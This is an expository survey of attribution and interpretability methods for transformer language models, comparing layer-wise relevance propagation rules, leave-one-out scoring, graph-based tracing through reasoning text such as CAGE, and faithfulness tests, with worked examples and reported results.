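Models that answer questions about pictures or recordings have a similar problem. They receive the picture or sound as tokens alongside the text, but sometimes describe things that are not in it. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses relevance shares to change such a model's behaviour as well as to measure it. The method is called LIME, but it is unrelated to the LIME that masks random words.

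Before the model generates each token, the method computes relevance with a version of LRP for transformers. It then adjusts the keys and values in every attention layer, in up to seven steps, to raise the share of relevance from the image or sound tokens and lower the share from the text. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original prediction keeps the changes small, and the method discards them before the next token.

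The average share of the image tokens rose from 0.10 to 0.17 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and that of the sound tokens rose from 0.34 to 0.42 in Qwen2-Audio-7B. The two models' shares can't be compared directly to measure how much more one relies on its input than the other, because the inputs contain different numbers of tokens and Allouche and Keshet rescaled the relevance scores before adding them up.

The changes in behaviour are better evidence, since they don't depend on the relevance scores. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. When the model described pictures, the proportion of descriptions with an invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%. The proportion of objects present that the descriptions mentioned also fell slightly, from 75.2% to 72%.

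To check that the shares themselves were responsible, Allouche and Keshet changed the target and kept everything else the same.

| Tokens whose share the method changes | Direction | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.2 |
| Random tokens | Up | 83.4 |
| All image tokens | Up | 90.4 |
| All image tokens | Down | 82.7 |
| Only the part of the image showing the object | Up | 92.1 |
| Only the part of the image showing the object | Down | 79.8 |

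Random changes had almost no effect, so the choice of tokens clearly matters. Lowering the share of the part that shows the object did more harm than lowering the share of the whole image, which suggests that the relevance scores identified the right part of the image.

This experiment used only questions about objects that were in the picture, because otherwise there would be no part to select. The correct answer was always "yes", so the model's errors were missed objects, not invented ones. A change that just made the model answer "yes" more often would also have raised accuracy. That can't explain the rise to 87.9% on the full set of questions, which also includes absent objects, but Allouche and Keshet did not repeat the comparison of targets on that set.

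## Relevance propagation compared with removing tokens

LRP is an attractive substitute for leave-one-out because it is much faster and gives the same scores in a linear network without biases. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this substitution works in transformers. The result depends heavily on how LRP handles attention.

### Two rules for attention

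Entry p of an attention head's output at position j is:

O_jp = Σ_i A_ji × V_ip

Entry p of an attention head's output is a sum of terms A_ji V_ip, where A_ji is the weight on token i and V_ip is entry p of that token's value vector. The ε-rule could divide the output's relevance among these terms if the weights were fixed parameters. But the head computes both the weights and the values from the text, so each term is a product of two quantities that depend on the input. LSTM gates pose the same problem, and the two main solutions for attention correspond to two of the rules for gates.

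CP-LRP (short for conservative propagation) comes from Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*. It holds the weights constant and sends all the relevance to the values, like the signal-takes-all rule:

R(V_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji × V_ip / O_jp) × R(O_jp)

R(A_ji) = 0

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead give half of each term's relevance to the value and half to the weight:

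R(V_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji × V_ip / 2O_jp) × R(O_jp)

R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji × V_ip / 2O_jp) × R(O_jp)

The weights' half then passes back through the softmax to the match scores z. For one position, the rule is:

R(z_i) = z_i × ( R(A_i) − A_i × Σ_k R(A_k) )

Each match score then divides its relevance equally between the query and the key.

Suppose a head reads two tokens with match scores of 1.1 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are the single numbers 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5. CP-LRP divides a relevance of 5 into 3 for the first value and 2 for the second. AttnLRP splits each of these shares equally between the value and its weight, so the first value and weight receive 1.5 each, and the second value and weight receive 1 each. The first match score then receives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, and the second receives 0. The first score's relevance is negative because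 raising that score would shift weight to the token with the smaller value and lower the output.

The weights had a total relevance of 2.5, but the match scores received −0.41. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 2.91 to a hidden bias, because a softmax over n tokens outputs weights of 1/n even when every match score is zero. AttnLRP therefore conserves the total only if the bias's share is included. Voita and colleagues had spread this share evenly over the match scores, which conserves the total but can give a large relevance to a score near zero. The next backward step then divides by that score. In one example, this method produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

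Both methods also hold the divisor in layer normalization constant. Gradient × input measures the effect of scaling a whole vector. Normalization cancels that effect, so the scores passed back through it add up to almost zero. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, holding the divisor constant helped more than holding the attention weights constant. They replaced every token of a short film review with an unknown-word token, restored the highest-scoring tokens first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Gradient × input scored 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant raised this to 0.855, holding only the divisor constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908.

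A program can compute CP-LRP as gradient × input if it treats the attention weights and normalization divisors as constants during the backward pass. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove that a program can also compute AttnLRP as gradient × input if it halves the derivative at every product of two computed quantities. A few changes to the backward pass therefore turn an absolute measure into an approximately relative one.

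### A product of three numbers

You et al. use the function y = x₁·x₂·x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. A program can compute it as (x₁·x₂)·x₃ or as x₁·(x₂·x₃). With the first bracketing, AttnLRP's equal-halves rule assigns 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁·x₂, then splits the product's share into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. With the second, x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
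|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Equal halves, (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal halves, x₁·(x₂·x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Leave-one-out gives every input a score of 24 because setting any one of them to zero lowers the output from 24 to 0. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one input, but the scores sum to 72, so they cannot be read as shares of the output.

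The equal-halves scores add up to 24, but x₃ gets twice as much as x₁ with one bracketing and half as much with the other. Its share is larger in the first case only because its derivative passes through one multiplication and is halved once, while the derivative of x₁ passes through two and is halved twice.

A method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Leave-one-out has this property because it uses only the network's outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that LRP lacks it, using equivalent networks that arrange their rectified linear units differently. A paper by You and colleagues extends the counterexample to products, which every attention head contains.

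Other relative measures avoid this fault, so it comes from dividing the total step by step. Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give 8 to each input. Achtibat et al. derive an equal division among N factors from Shapley values, so their rule would also give 8 if the program treated the product as a single operation. You et al. suggest a similar remedy, merging larger parts of the attention computation before propagating relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead defines a rule for each elementary operation. New architectures then need no new rules, but the steps are smaller, so the order of operations can affect the scores at more points.

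CP-LRP has the same problem in this example. If x₃ plays the role of the value and x₁·x₂ the role of the weight, x₃ gets all 24 units of relevance.

To test the effect in a trained network, You and colleagues used linear attention, which has no softmax, so (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are the same function of the queries Q, keys K and values V. They trained such networks on small images of handwritten digits and gave both versions the same weights. The AttnLRP scores of the two versions correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance alone doesn't produce agreement with removal. In ordinary attention, the softmax is applied between the two products, so they can't be regrouped, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the problem matters there.

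### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You et al. then studied BERT models that classify film reviews from two datasets, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (long reviews). They computed leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time and recording the change in the predicted class's logit. The table shows each method's average correlation with those scores. It also shows a deletion gap, which is the model's average output when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first minus its average output when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first. A larger gap is better.

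| Method | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which uses the derivative at the current match scores and may therefore predict the effect of a removal poorly. Holding the attention weights constant only in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for layers 1 to 6, so most of the disagreement arises in the later half of the network. On IMDB, the choice of rule made almost no difference to the correlation.

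The correlations may understate the agreement. You et al. divided each text's scores by their sum before computing the correlations, and dividing by a negative sum reverses a correlation's sign. Some of the averages near zero, especially for integrated gradients, could therefore come from positive and negative correlations that cancel out.

AttnLRP narrowly beat leave-one-out on the SST deletion test, with a gap of 0.83 against 0.78, even though that test consists of removals. But a difference of 0.05 is weak evidence for one method over another, because the gap is sensitive to details of the method. Using AttnLRP's rule in the first layer and CP-LRP's in the other eleven gave 0.98, compared with 0.79 for CP-LRP throughout. On IMDB, both versions of LRP had more than twice the gap of leave-one-out, which is much stronger evidence in LRP's favor.

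### Leave-one-out as a standard

Whether a low correlation with leave-one-out counts against LRP depends on what the user wants to know. A user who plans to delete one sentence from a prompt needs to know the effect of that deletion, which leave-one-out measures directly. But leave-one-out can miss redundant evidence, which matters to a user who wants to know what a prediction is based on. You et al. treat leave-one-out as the ground truth for a feature's importance, which is reasonable for the first user but not the second.

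On IMDB, leave-one-out did worse than both versions of LRP in both directions of the deletion test. Redundancy, which is common in long reviews, seems to explain this. If it gives important words leave-one-out scores near zero, those words rank low, which should hurt leave-one-out in both directions. The results may also be partly due to You and colleagues deleting IMDB tokens in blocks of 16 but computing leave-one-out for single tokens.

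Redundancy can't be the whole explanation on SST. Leave-one-out was worse than LRP at choosing which tokens to remove first, but better at choosing which to remove last. It identified unimportant tokens well but did less well with combinations of important ones.

Removal also creates unusual inputs. BERT was trained on text in which some tokens were replaced by a placeholder, but masking a token from attention leaves a gap in the sentence. You et al. acknowledge that this may distort their standard. The output can then change for reasons other than lost information, as it did with the LSTMs trained to subtract and with attention sinks.

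Researchers disagree about how repeated text should be scored. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes tests that repeat an instruction in prompts to GPT-2, OPT and Mistral models. It counts stronger suppression of the repetition as better, whereas a Shapley value would divide the credit equally among interchangeable copies.

The cost of leave-one-out is the main practical reason to accept a substitute. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce it by measuring the effects of removals during training and using them to learn how much each attention head's weights should count. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the leave-one-out values themselves. They give each token a setting w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (masked), then expand the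 model's output as a Taylor series around the full prompt:

1. One backward pass gives the first-order term for every token, which is a gradient score.
2. Differentiating that gradient in random directions gives estimates of the higher-order terms.
3. For the few tokens with the largest expected errors, the method masks the token and runs the model.

If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, although each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run. Liaw and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B with a prompt of only 12 passages, and they note that 12 direct removals may be faster at that size. The experiment supports the assumption that the terms shrink quickly, but only for one prompt, and it doesn't yet show that the method saves computation on a long one.

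### The case for AttnLRP

CP-LRP gives no relevance to queries and keys, so a token that affects the prediction only by directing attention to another token gets none. The signal-takes-all rule likewise gave none to the moneybag that opened an LSTM's input gate. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this makes CP-LRP less faithful, and they compared the two methods on models much larger than BERT.

The first two columns of the table show deletion gaps for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The last two show how often the highest-scoring token was part of the marked answer when Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL were given questions about a passage. AtMan suppresses the attention to one token at a time and records the effect, so it is close to leave-one-out.

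| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP came first in every column and did far better than AtMan in the deletion tests. The answer columns are weaker evidence because, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge, a model may use words outside the marked answer.

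AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP is 0.46 on Mixtral but only 0.03 on Flan-T5. Mixtral sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, using another softmax to choose them. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large difference to these expert layers, so it is weak evidence about attention. In You and colleagues' experiment on IMDB reviews, AttnLRP's deletion gap was 45% larger than CP-LRP's with Llama 2 but 6% smaller with BERT.

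### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on subject–verb agreement, using a test that does not delete tokens. They took about 29,000 sentences from real text and used each method to explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms, so a shift common to both logits could not affect the scores. A method succeeded on a sentence if one of its two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. They used only sentences in which the model had chosen the right form.

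The comparison includes ALTI-Logit, an extension of ALTI that divides up a particular logit and holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. "Gradient" is an unsigned measure of the gradient's size. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 68.8 | 77.5 | – | 77.5 | 29.2 | 8.0 |
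| BERT large | 56.0 | 64.1 | – | 55.5 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8 | 70.5 | 86.7 | 59.2 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3 | 77.9 | 88.5 | 57.9 | 32.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 69.0 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 61.4 | 27.5 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP outperformed CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but did worse than it on GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit was best. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models have mostly similar parts. Unlike those of BERT and GPT-2, Llama's feed-forward layers also multiply two computed quantities. This might contribute to AttnLRP's large lead on Llama, but it can't explain why the results for BERT and GPT-2 differ.

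The gradient's size did as well as AttnLRP on BERT base, consistent with its success on planted clues in BERT, but it was barely better than chance on Llama. Its good results on BERT therefore don't extend to these newer models, at least for this task. Arras and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out, so the experiment doesn't show whether LRP or removal finds the subject more reliably.

### Rules proposed in 2026

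New methods still differ in how they treat attention. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives new propagation rules from game theory and, like CP-LRP, sends relevance only through the values. On an image transformer, its scores matched the object's location better with this approach (0.711) than when ordinary derivatives also passed through the attention weights (0.624). In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which studies models of gene activity in individual cells, replacing AttnLRP's rule with CP-LRP's hardly changed the rankings for one model; the new rankings had correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 with the original ones.

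Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, also use CP-LRP's rule, but their main concern is that relevance can disappear unnoticed. They extended AttnLRP to multi-resolution image transformers, using ordinary gradients wherever no LRP rule existed. In five such models, the relevance either collapsed to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times its proper size. The resulting heatmaps still passed tests of whether the highest score fell on the object, because scores that add up to zero still have a maximum. Comparing the total relevance at each layer with the output would have caught the error, but the total must include every recipient. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that in transformers that add position vectors to the embeddings, omitting those vectors' relevance makes the total wrong.

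Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, make the division adjustable, with separate proportions for the query, key and value. The defaults are 25%, 25% and 50%, the same as AttnLRP's two successive halvings. A similar setting controls the products in feed-forward layers. When they varied both settings together, scores for input tokens were most faithful with 50 to 70% on the paths that carry content, such as the values, while scores for internal components were best with only about 20% there. The right division therefore seems to depend on what the scores are for, and conservation can't determine it, because any proportions that add up to 100% preserve the total.

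In practice, the method doesn't preserve the total either. It uses AttnLRP's softmax approximation, which absorbs about 2.3% of the relevance per layer. These losses accumulate. At the input, the normalized gap between the logit and the sum of the scores was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient × input. So the scores, though designed to be relative, don't divide the whole logit among the tokens.

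Even so, relevance can agree well with the effects of interventions. Jantsch and colleagues computed relevance scores for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on a task that requires the model to work out which of two people receives something. They also measured each head's effect by activation patching, which is an absolute measure. The scores correlated with these effects at 0.80, and the two measures shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was largely noise.

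## Tracing a language model's answer back to its prompt

A current language model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before its answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) points out that each generated token depends on all the previous ones. The prompt therefore influences the answer partly through text the model wrote itself.

Suppose a prompt reads "Ann has 3 boxes. Each box holds 4 pens. She gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 − 5 = 7", and finally "The answer is 7." When it writes the last 7, it can copy the number from the line above. An attribution method applied to that token will probably give most of the score to the line above and hardly any to the boxes in the prompt. This may accurately describe the last step, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which facts in the prompt led to the answer. Pan, Liu and colleagues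 (2026) write in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that existing tools tend to credit the model's intermediate thoughts instead of the original input.

A common workaround is to discard the scores of the generated tokens and keep only those of the prompt tokens. The remaining scores measure the prompt's direct influence on the answer but omit its influence through the reasoning.

### Multiplying shares along paths

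Shares can be multiplied to trace indirect influence. If 80% of the influence on the answer comes from line 2, and 60% of the influence on line 2 comes from line 1, then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the influence on the answer comes from line 1 through line 2. Absolute scores cannot be combined this way. If removing the first fact lowers the log-probability of line 1 by 4, and removing line 1 lowers that of line 2 by 3, the product, 12, is not a change in log-probability.

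The table gives invented shares for the example. Each row adds up to 1.

| Influence on | 3 boxes | 4 pens per box | 5 pens given away | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1, "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Line 2, "12 − 5 = 7" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Line 3, "The answer is 7" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The calculation replaces each generated line with the prompt facts behind it:

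1. Line 1 depends only on the prompt, so its shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0).
2. Line 2 takes 0.6 of line 1's shares, which is (0.3, 0.3, 0), and adds its own direct share of 0.4 for the third fact. The result is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).
3. Line 3 takes 0.8 of line 2's shares, which is (0.24, 0.24, 0.32), and adds its direct share of 0.2. The result is (0.24, 0.24, 0.52).

The final shares add up to 1 because each line's result is a weighted average of shares that themselves add up to 1. With the direct scores alone, the third fact would have all of the prompt's influence. Attention rollout uses the same multiplication, but from layer to layer within a single prediction.

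The multiplication assumes that line 2 draws on all of line 1, which may not be true. Suppose line 1 had been "Ann has 12 pens", with the name coming from the first fact and the number from the first two. Line 2 uses only the number, but it inherits the shares of the whole line, including the influence behind the name. Scoring single tokens instead of whole lines reduces this problem but takes more computation.

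### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turn this idea into a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). It works with any attribution method that can score the influence of earlier text on a generated token or sentence. In their experiments, the units are sentences. CAGE scores every earlier sentence for every generated one, sets negative scores to zero, and divides each row of scores by its sum:

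A_ij = max(T_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(T_ik, 0)

T_ij is the original score of sentence j for generated sentence i, and A_ij is the resulting share. This step turns an absolute measure such as leave-one-out into a relative one. The total influence over paths of every length is then:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

A² contains the paths with two steps, A³ those with three, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can depend only on earlier text. The paper also gives a formula for a single row, but taken literally, it counts only paths of one or two steps and would give the boxes in the example no influence. To explain an answer of several sentences, CAGE adds up the rows of Y for those sentences and reports the columns that belong to the prompt.

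Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 8 billion. They used three datasets:

- **Facts.** The prompt contains nine claims from Wikipedia and asks the model to list three of them.
- **Math.** These are word problems that take several steps, with the distractor "Unrelated sentence." inserted among the real ones.
- **MorehopQA.** These questions require the model to combine facts from a long text and then reason about the result.

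Deletion tests compared CAGE with the one-step workaround by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens. The tests used two metrics, RISE and MAS, for which lower is better. RISE is the area under the deletion curve, and MAS also accounts for how well the sizes of the attribution scores match the changes in the output. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons. With the two larger models, its improvement on MorehopQA and Facts averaged 11% and reached 30%. On the math problems, with all four models, it averaged 16% and reached 37%.

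The size of the improvement depended on the method that supplied the original scores. The table shows RISE for the larger Qwen model on MorehopQA.

| Source of the scores | One step | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, change in log-probability | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Leave-one-out, KL divergence | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent, which replaces text with plausible alternatives | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 |
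| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 |

The methods that alter the text gave the best results with CAGE, so an absolute measure can be a good starting point for relative scores.

On the math problems, Walker and Ewetz also measured how many of the necessary sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. This metric is less convincing, because even shares score well whether or not the model used the sentences equally. In the pens example, an equal share is 0.33, so the third fact's 0.52 would count as a failure.

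Other researchers have found that tracing influence through intermediate text helps in other settings. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a method that traces each of an AI agent's turns in a conversation with a user back through its own context. With two of the scoring methods tested, tracing raised the accuracy of the recovered links between turns by 23 to 44 percentage points. A scorer that only compares the meanings of texts found 76.5% of the source turns in one dataset with tracing and 39.8% without it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the same approach to models that reason about images.

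### What normalizing discards

Dividing the scores by their sum discards their absolute size. If no earlier sentence had much influence on a step, perhaps because the model had memorized the next phrase, CAGE still gives the earlier sentences shares that sum to one. It then multiplies these shares along the paths like any others. Softmax attention weights must also sum to one, but attention sinks absorb the weight a head doesn't need. CAGE has no equivalent sink. The formula also fails if a row has no positive scores.

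Adding up rows causes a related problem when the answer has several parts. Each row adds 1 to the total, so a closing pleasantry counts as much as the sentence that states the result.

Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero, which removes evidence against a step. They do this because two negative influences in a row would multiply to a positive one, and positive and negative paths could cancel. Without normalization, the products can also grow from step to step until a single sentence outweighs the rest.

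Walker and Ewetz tested both choices on 100 MorehopQA questions with the larger Qwen model. With leave-one-out scores, RISE (lower is better) was 0.241 for the one-step method and 0.186 for CAGE. Leaving out the normalization gave 0.212, and keeping the negative scores as well gave 0.214. They conclude that relaxing either rule consistently makes the results worse, but with attention × integrated gradients, leaving out the normalization gave 0.346, slightly better than CAGE's 0.351. Normalization seems to matter most for leave-one-out scores, which have no fixed total to limit the size of the products.

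### Keeping the size of the effect

An absolute method keeps the magnitudes that a relative one loses, but its scores can't be multiplied together. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning in turn and records how the average log-probability per token changes in every later sentence. One run of the model measures a removal's effect on all later sentences, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of sentences. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues then fit a linear model to the results. If each run removes one sentence and the fit has no penalty for large coefficients, the coefficients are exactly the leave-one-out scores.

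In this method, a step that depended on nothing in particular has scores near zero, so a reader can identify it. However, when the method removes a sentence, it leaves the later text in place. If the statement about the boxes is removed but "3 × 4 = 12" remains, the probability of the final 7 may hardly change. The scores therefore measure direct effects, and the prompt's indirect effect on the answer is spread over several entries. On a set of school math problems, the method outperformed Bogdan and colleagues' earlier masking method by up to 15 to 30% in deletion tests, depending on the model.

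*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a total that is not fixed at 1. The total is the change in the log-probability of the whole response between a run on the original prompt and a run where end-of-text tokens replace the words under study. The response stays the same in both runs. Its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the total includes the prompt's effect on the reasoning as well as on the answer. In the pens example, masking the boxes would make "3 × 4 = 12" less likely, and the total would include that decrease.

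DeltaTrace divides the total by passing it back through the network using slopes measured between the two runs, instead of the derivatives used in ordinary backpropagation. For example, the saturating function that integrated gradients was designed to handle rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 2. The slope between these points is ½, which gives the correct contribution of ½ × 2 = 1. When both factors of a product change, each gets half of their joint effect. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and its value from 1 to 3, so their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8. The weight's contribution is its change times the average value, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the value's contribution is its change times the average weight, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. These add up to the full increase of 1.6.

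The resulting scores have signs and add up to the measured change, so a small change gives a small total. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on ten of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. On competition-style math problems, its RISE was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace (the method of Pan and colleagues) and 0.368 for AttnLRP. It also found more of the planted sentences in long documents than the other methods, but when there were eight facts to find, its top-ranked tenth of the text contained only 13.6% of the evidence.

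DeltaTrace counts every token of the response equally. A prompt sentence that affects only the wording of the reasoning can therefore score as high as one that affects the answer. Counting only the answer's tokens would fix this, but the total would then leave out the prompt's effect on the reasoning, because the reasoning stays fixed.

### The same calculation inside the network

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) apply the calculation behind CAGE to a language model's internal parts. They train a second network to reproduce part of the model's computation with features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph that connects the input tokens and the active features to the model's output. Each connection has a signed weight equal to the source feature's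 activity times the strength of its link to the target. The weights into a feature add up to that feature's input, a total that differs from feature to feature.

A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each weight, divide the weights into each node by their sum, and calculate:

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I = A + A² + A³ + …

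This is the same matrix as CAGE's Y. A node's influence is the sum of its entries in B for the possible output tokens, each weighted by that token's probability. Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, typically a tenth of all nodes.

CAGE's rule sets negative weights to zero, while the influence score uses their absolute values. If a feature has incoming weights of 3 and −1, CAGE's rule would give shares of 1 and 0, while the absolute values give 0.75 and 0.25. A node that works against the output can therefore have a high influence score, which makes sense when the purpose is to avoid deleting important nodes. The score alone doesn't show whether a node supports the output, but the graph also keeps the signed weights.

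Ameisen and colleagues also checked the influence scores against an absolute measure. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and recorded the KL divergence from the original prediction. Influence matched these effects best, followed by the weight of a feature's direct connection to the output, and then the feature's activity. The normalized scores omit the size of the total effect, but they are still useful for ranking features.

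The graphs hold attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, so they also leave out any influence a word has by changing where the model attends. When the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had minimal influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect was on where the model attended.

### When larger scores look better

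An ordinary deletion test uses only the ranking of the tokens, so multiplying every score by ten changes nothing. Some newer tests also use the size of the scores, and their results can depend on whether a method's scores happen to be large. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two tests called Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Both set token embeddings to zero at random. In Soft-NS, the probability of keeping a token equals its score, which must lie between 0 and 1. In Soft-NC, it equals 1 minus the score. The results are:

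Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

D_keep and D_remove are the distances between the model's original output probabilities and those for the altered text, and D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. A higher result is better in both tests, since keeping the high-scoring tokens should leave the output almost unchanged and removing them should change it a lot.

On average, Soft-NS keeps a number of tokens equal to the sum of their scores. Without rescaling, shares that add up to 1 would keep an average of one token, however long the text, while absolute scores close to 1 would keep nearly all of it. A method can therefore do well by keeping more text, regardless of how it ranks the tokens.

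Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all the scores of a text to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σ s_i^α = π

m is the number of tokens. Every method then keeps the same expected amount of text. Repeating the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the reported score is the area under it.

The table shows Soft-NS for Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews. Value zeroing is a form of leave-one-out that sets a token's internal representation to zero. The two Soft-NS columns have different scales, so only their rankings can be compared.

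| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original Soft-NS | Controlled Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

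In the original test, random scores came second because they kept the most words. After the correction, they came last, while attention weights and value zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two.

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's attribution method. It multiplies a token's value vector by the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention output, and by a score for how well the token matches the current position. This score is rescaled to between 0 and 1 instead of passed through a softmax, so several tokens can score high at once, which helps explain why the method kept 62 words.

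Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM ranked first in the controlled version of Soft-NC for both Llama and Mistral, but only seventh of nine in controlled Soft-NS. Its Soft-NC lead is less secure than the averages suggest, because for Llama it comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values are several times larger than elsewhere. On the other four datasets, attention weights and value zeroing both average 0.57, compared with 0.55 for Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan also used results from these same tests to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset.

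The correction equalizes the amount of text kept but does not remove every effect of scale. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them in the same proportions, at 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01. With a target of 0.5, the first scores stay the same and the second become about 0.60, 0.53 and 0.37. Both methods then keep half the tokens on average, but the first is much more likely to keep the right ones. Rescaling every method's scores to the same range first would prevent the difference in this case.

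Huang and Chan found that, even with the correction, attribution methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 0.5. They leave open whether the models need that much context or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. A third possibility is that a text with most of its embeddings set to zero is too strange for the model's output to mean much.

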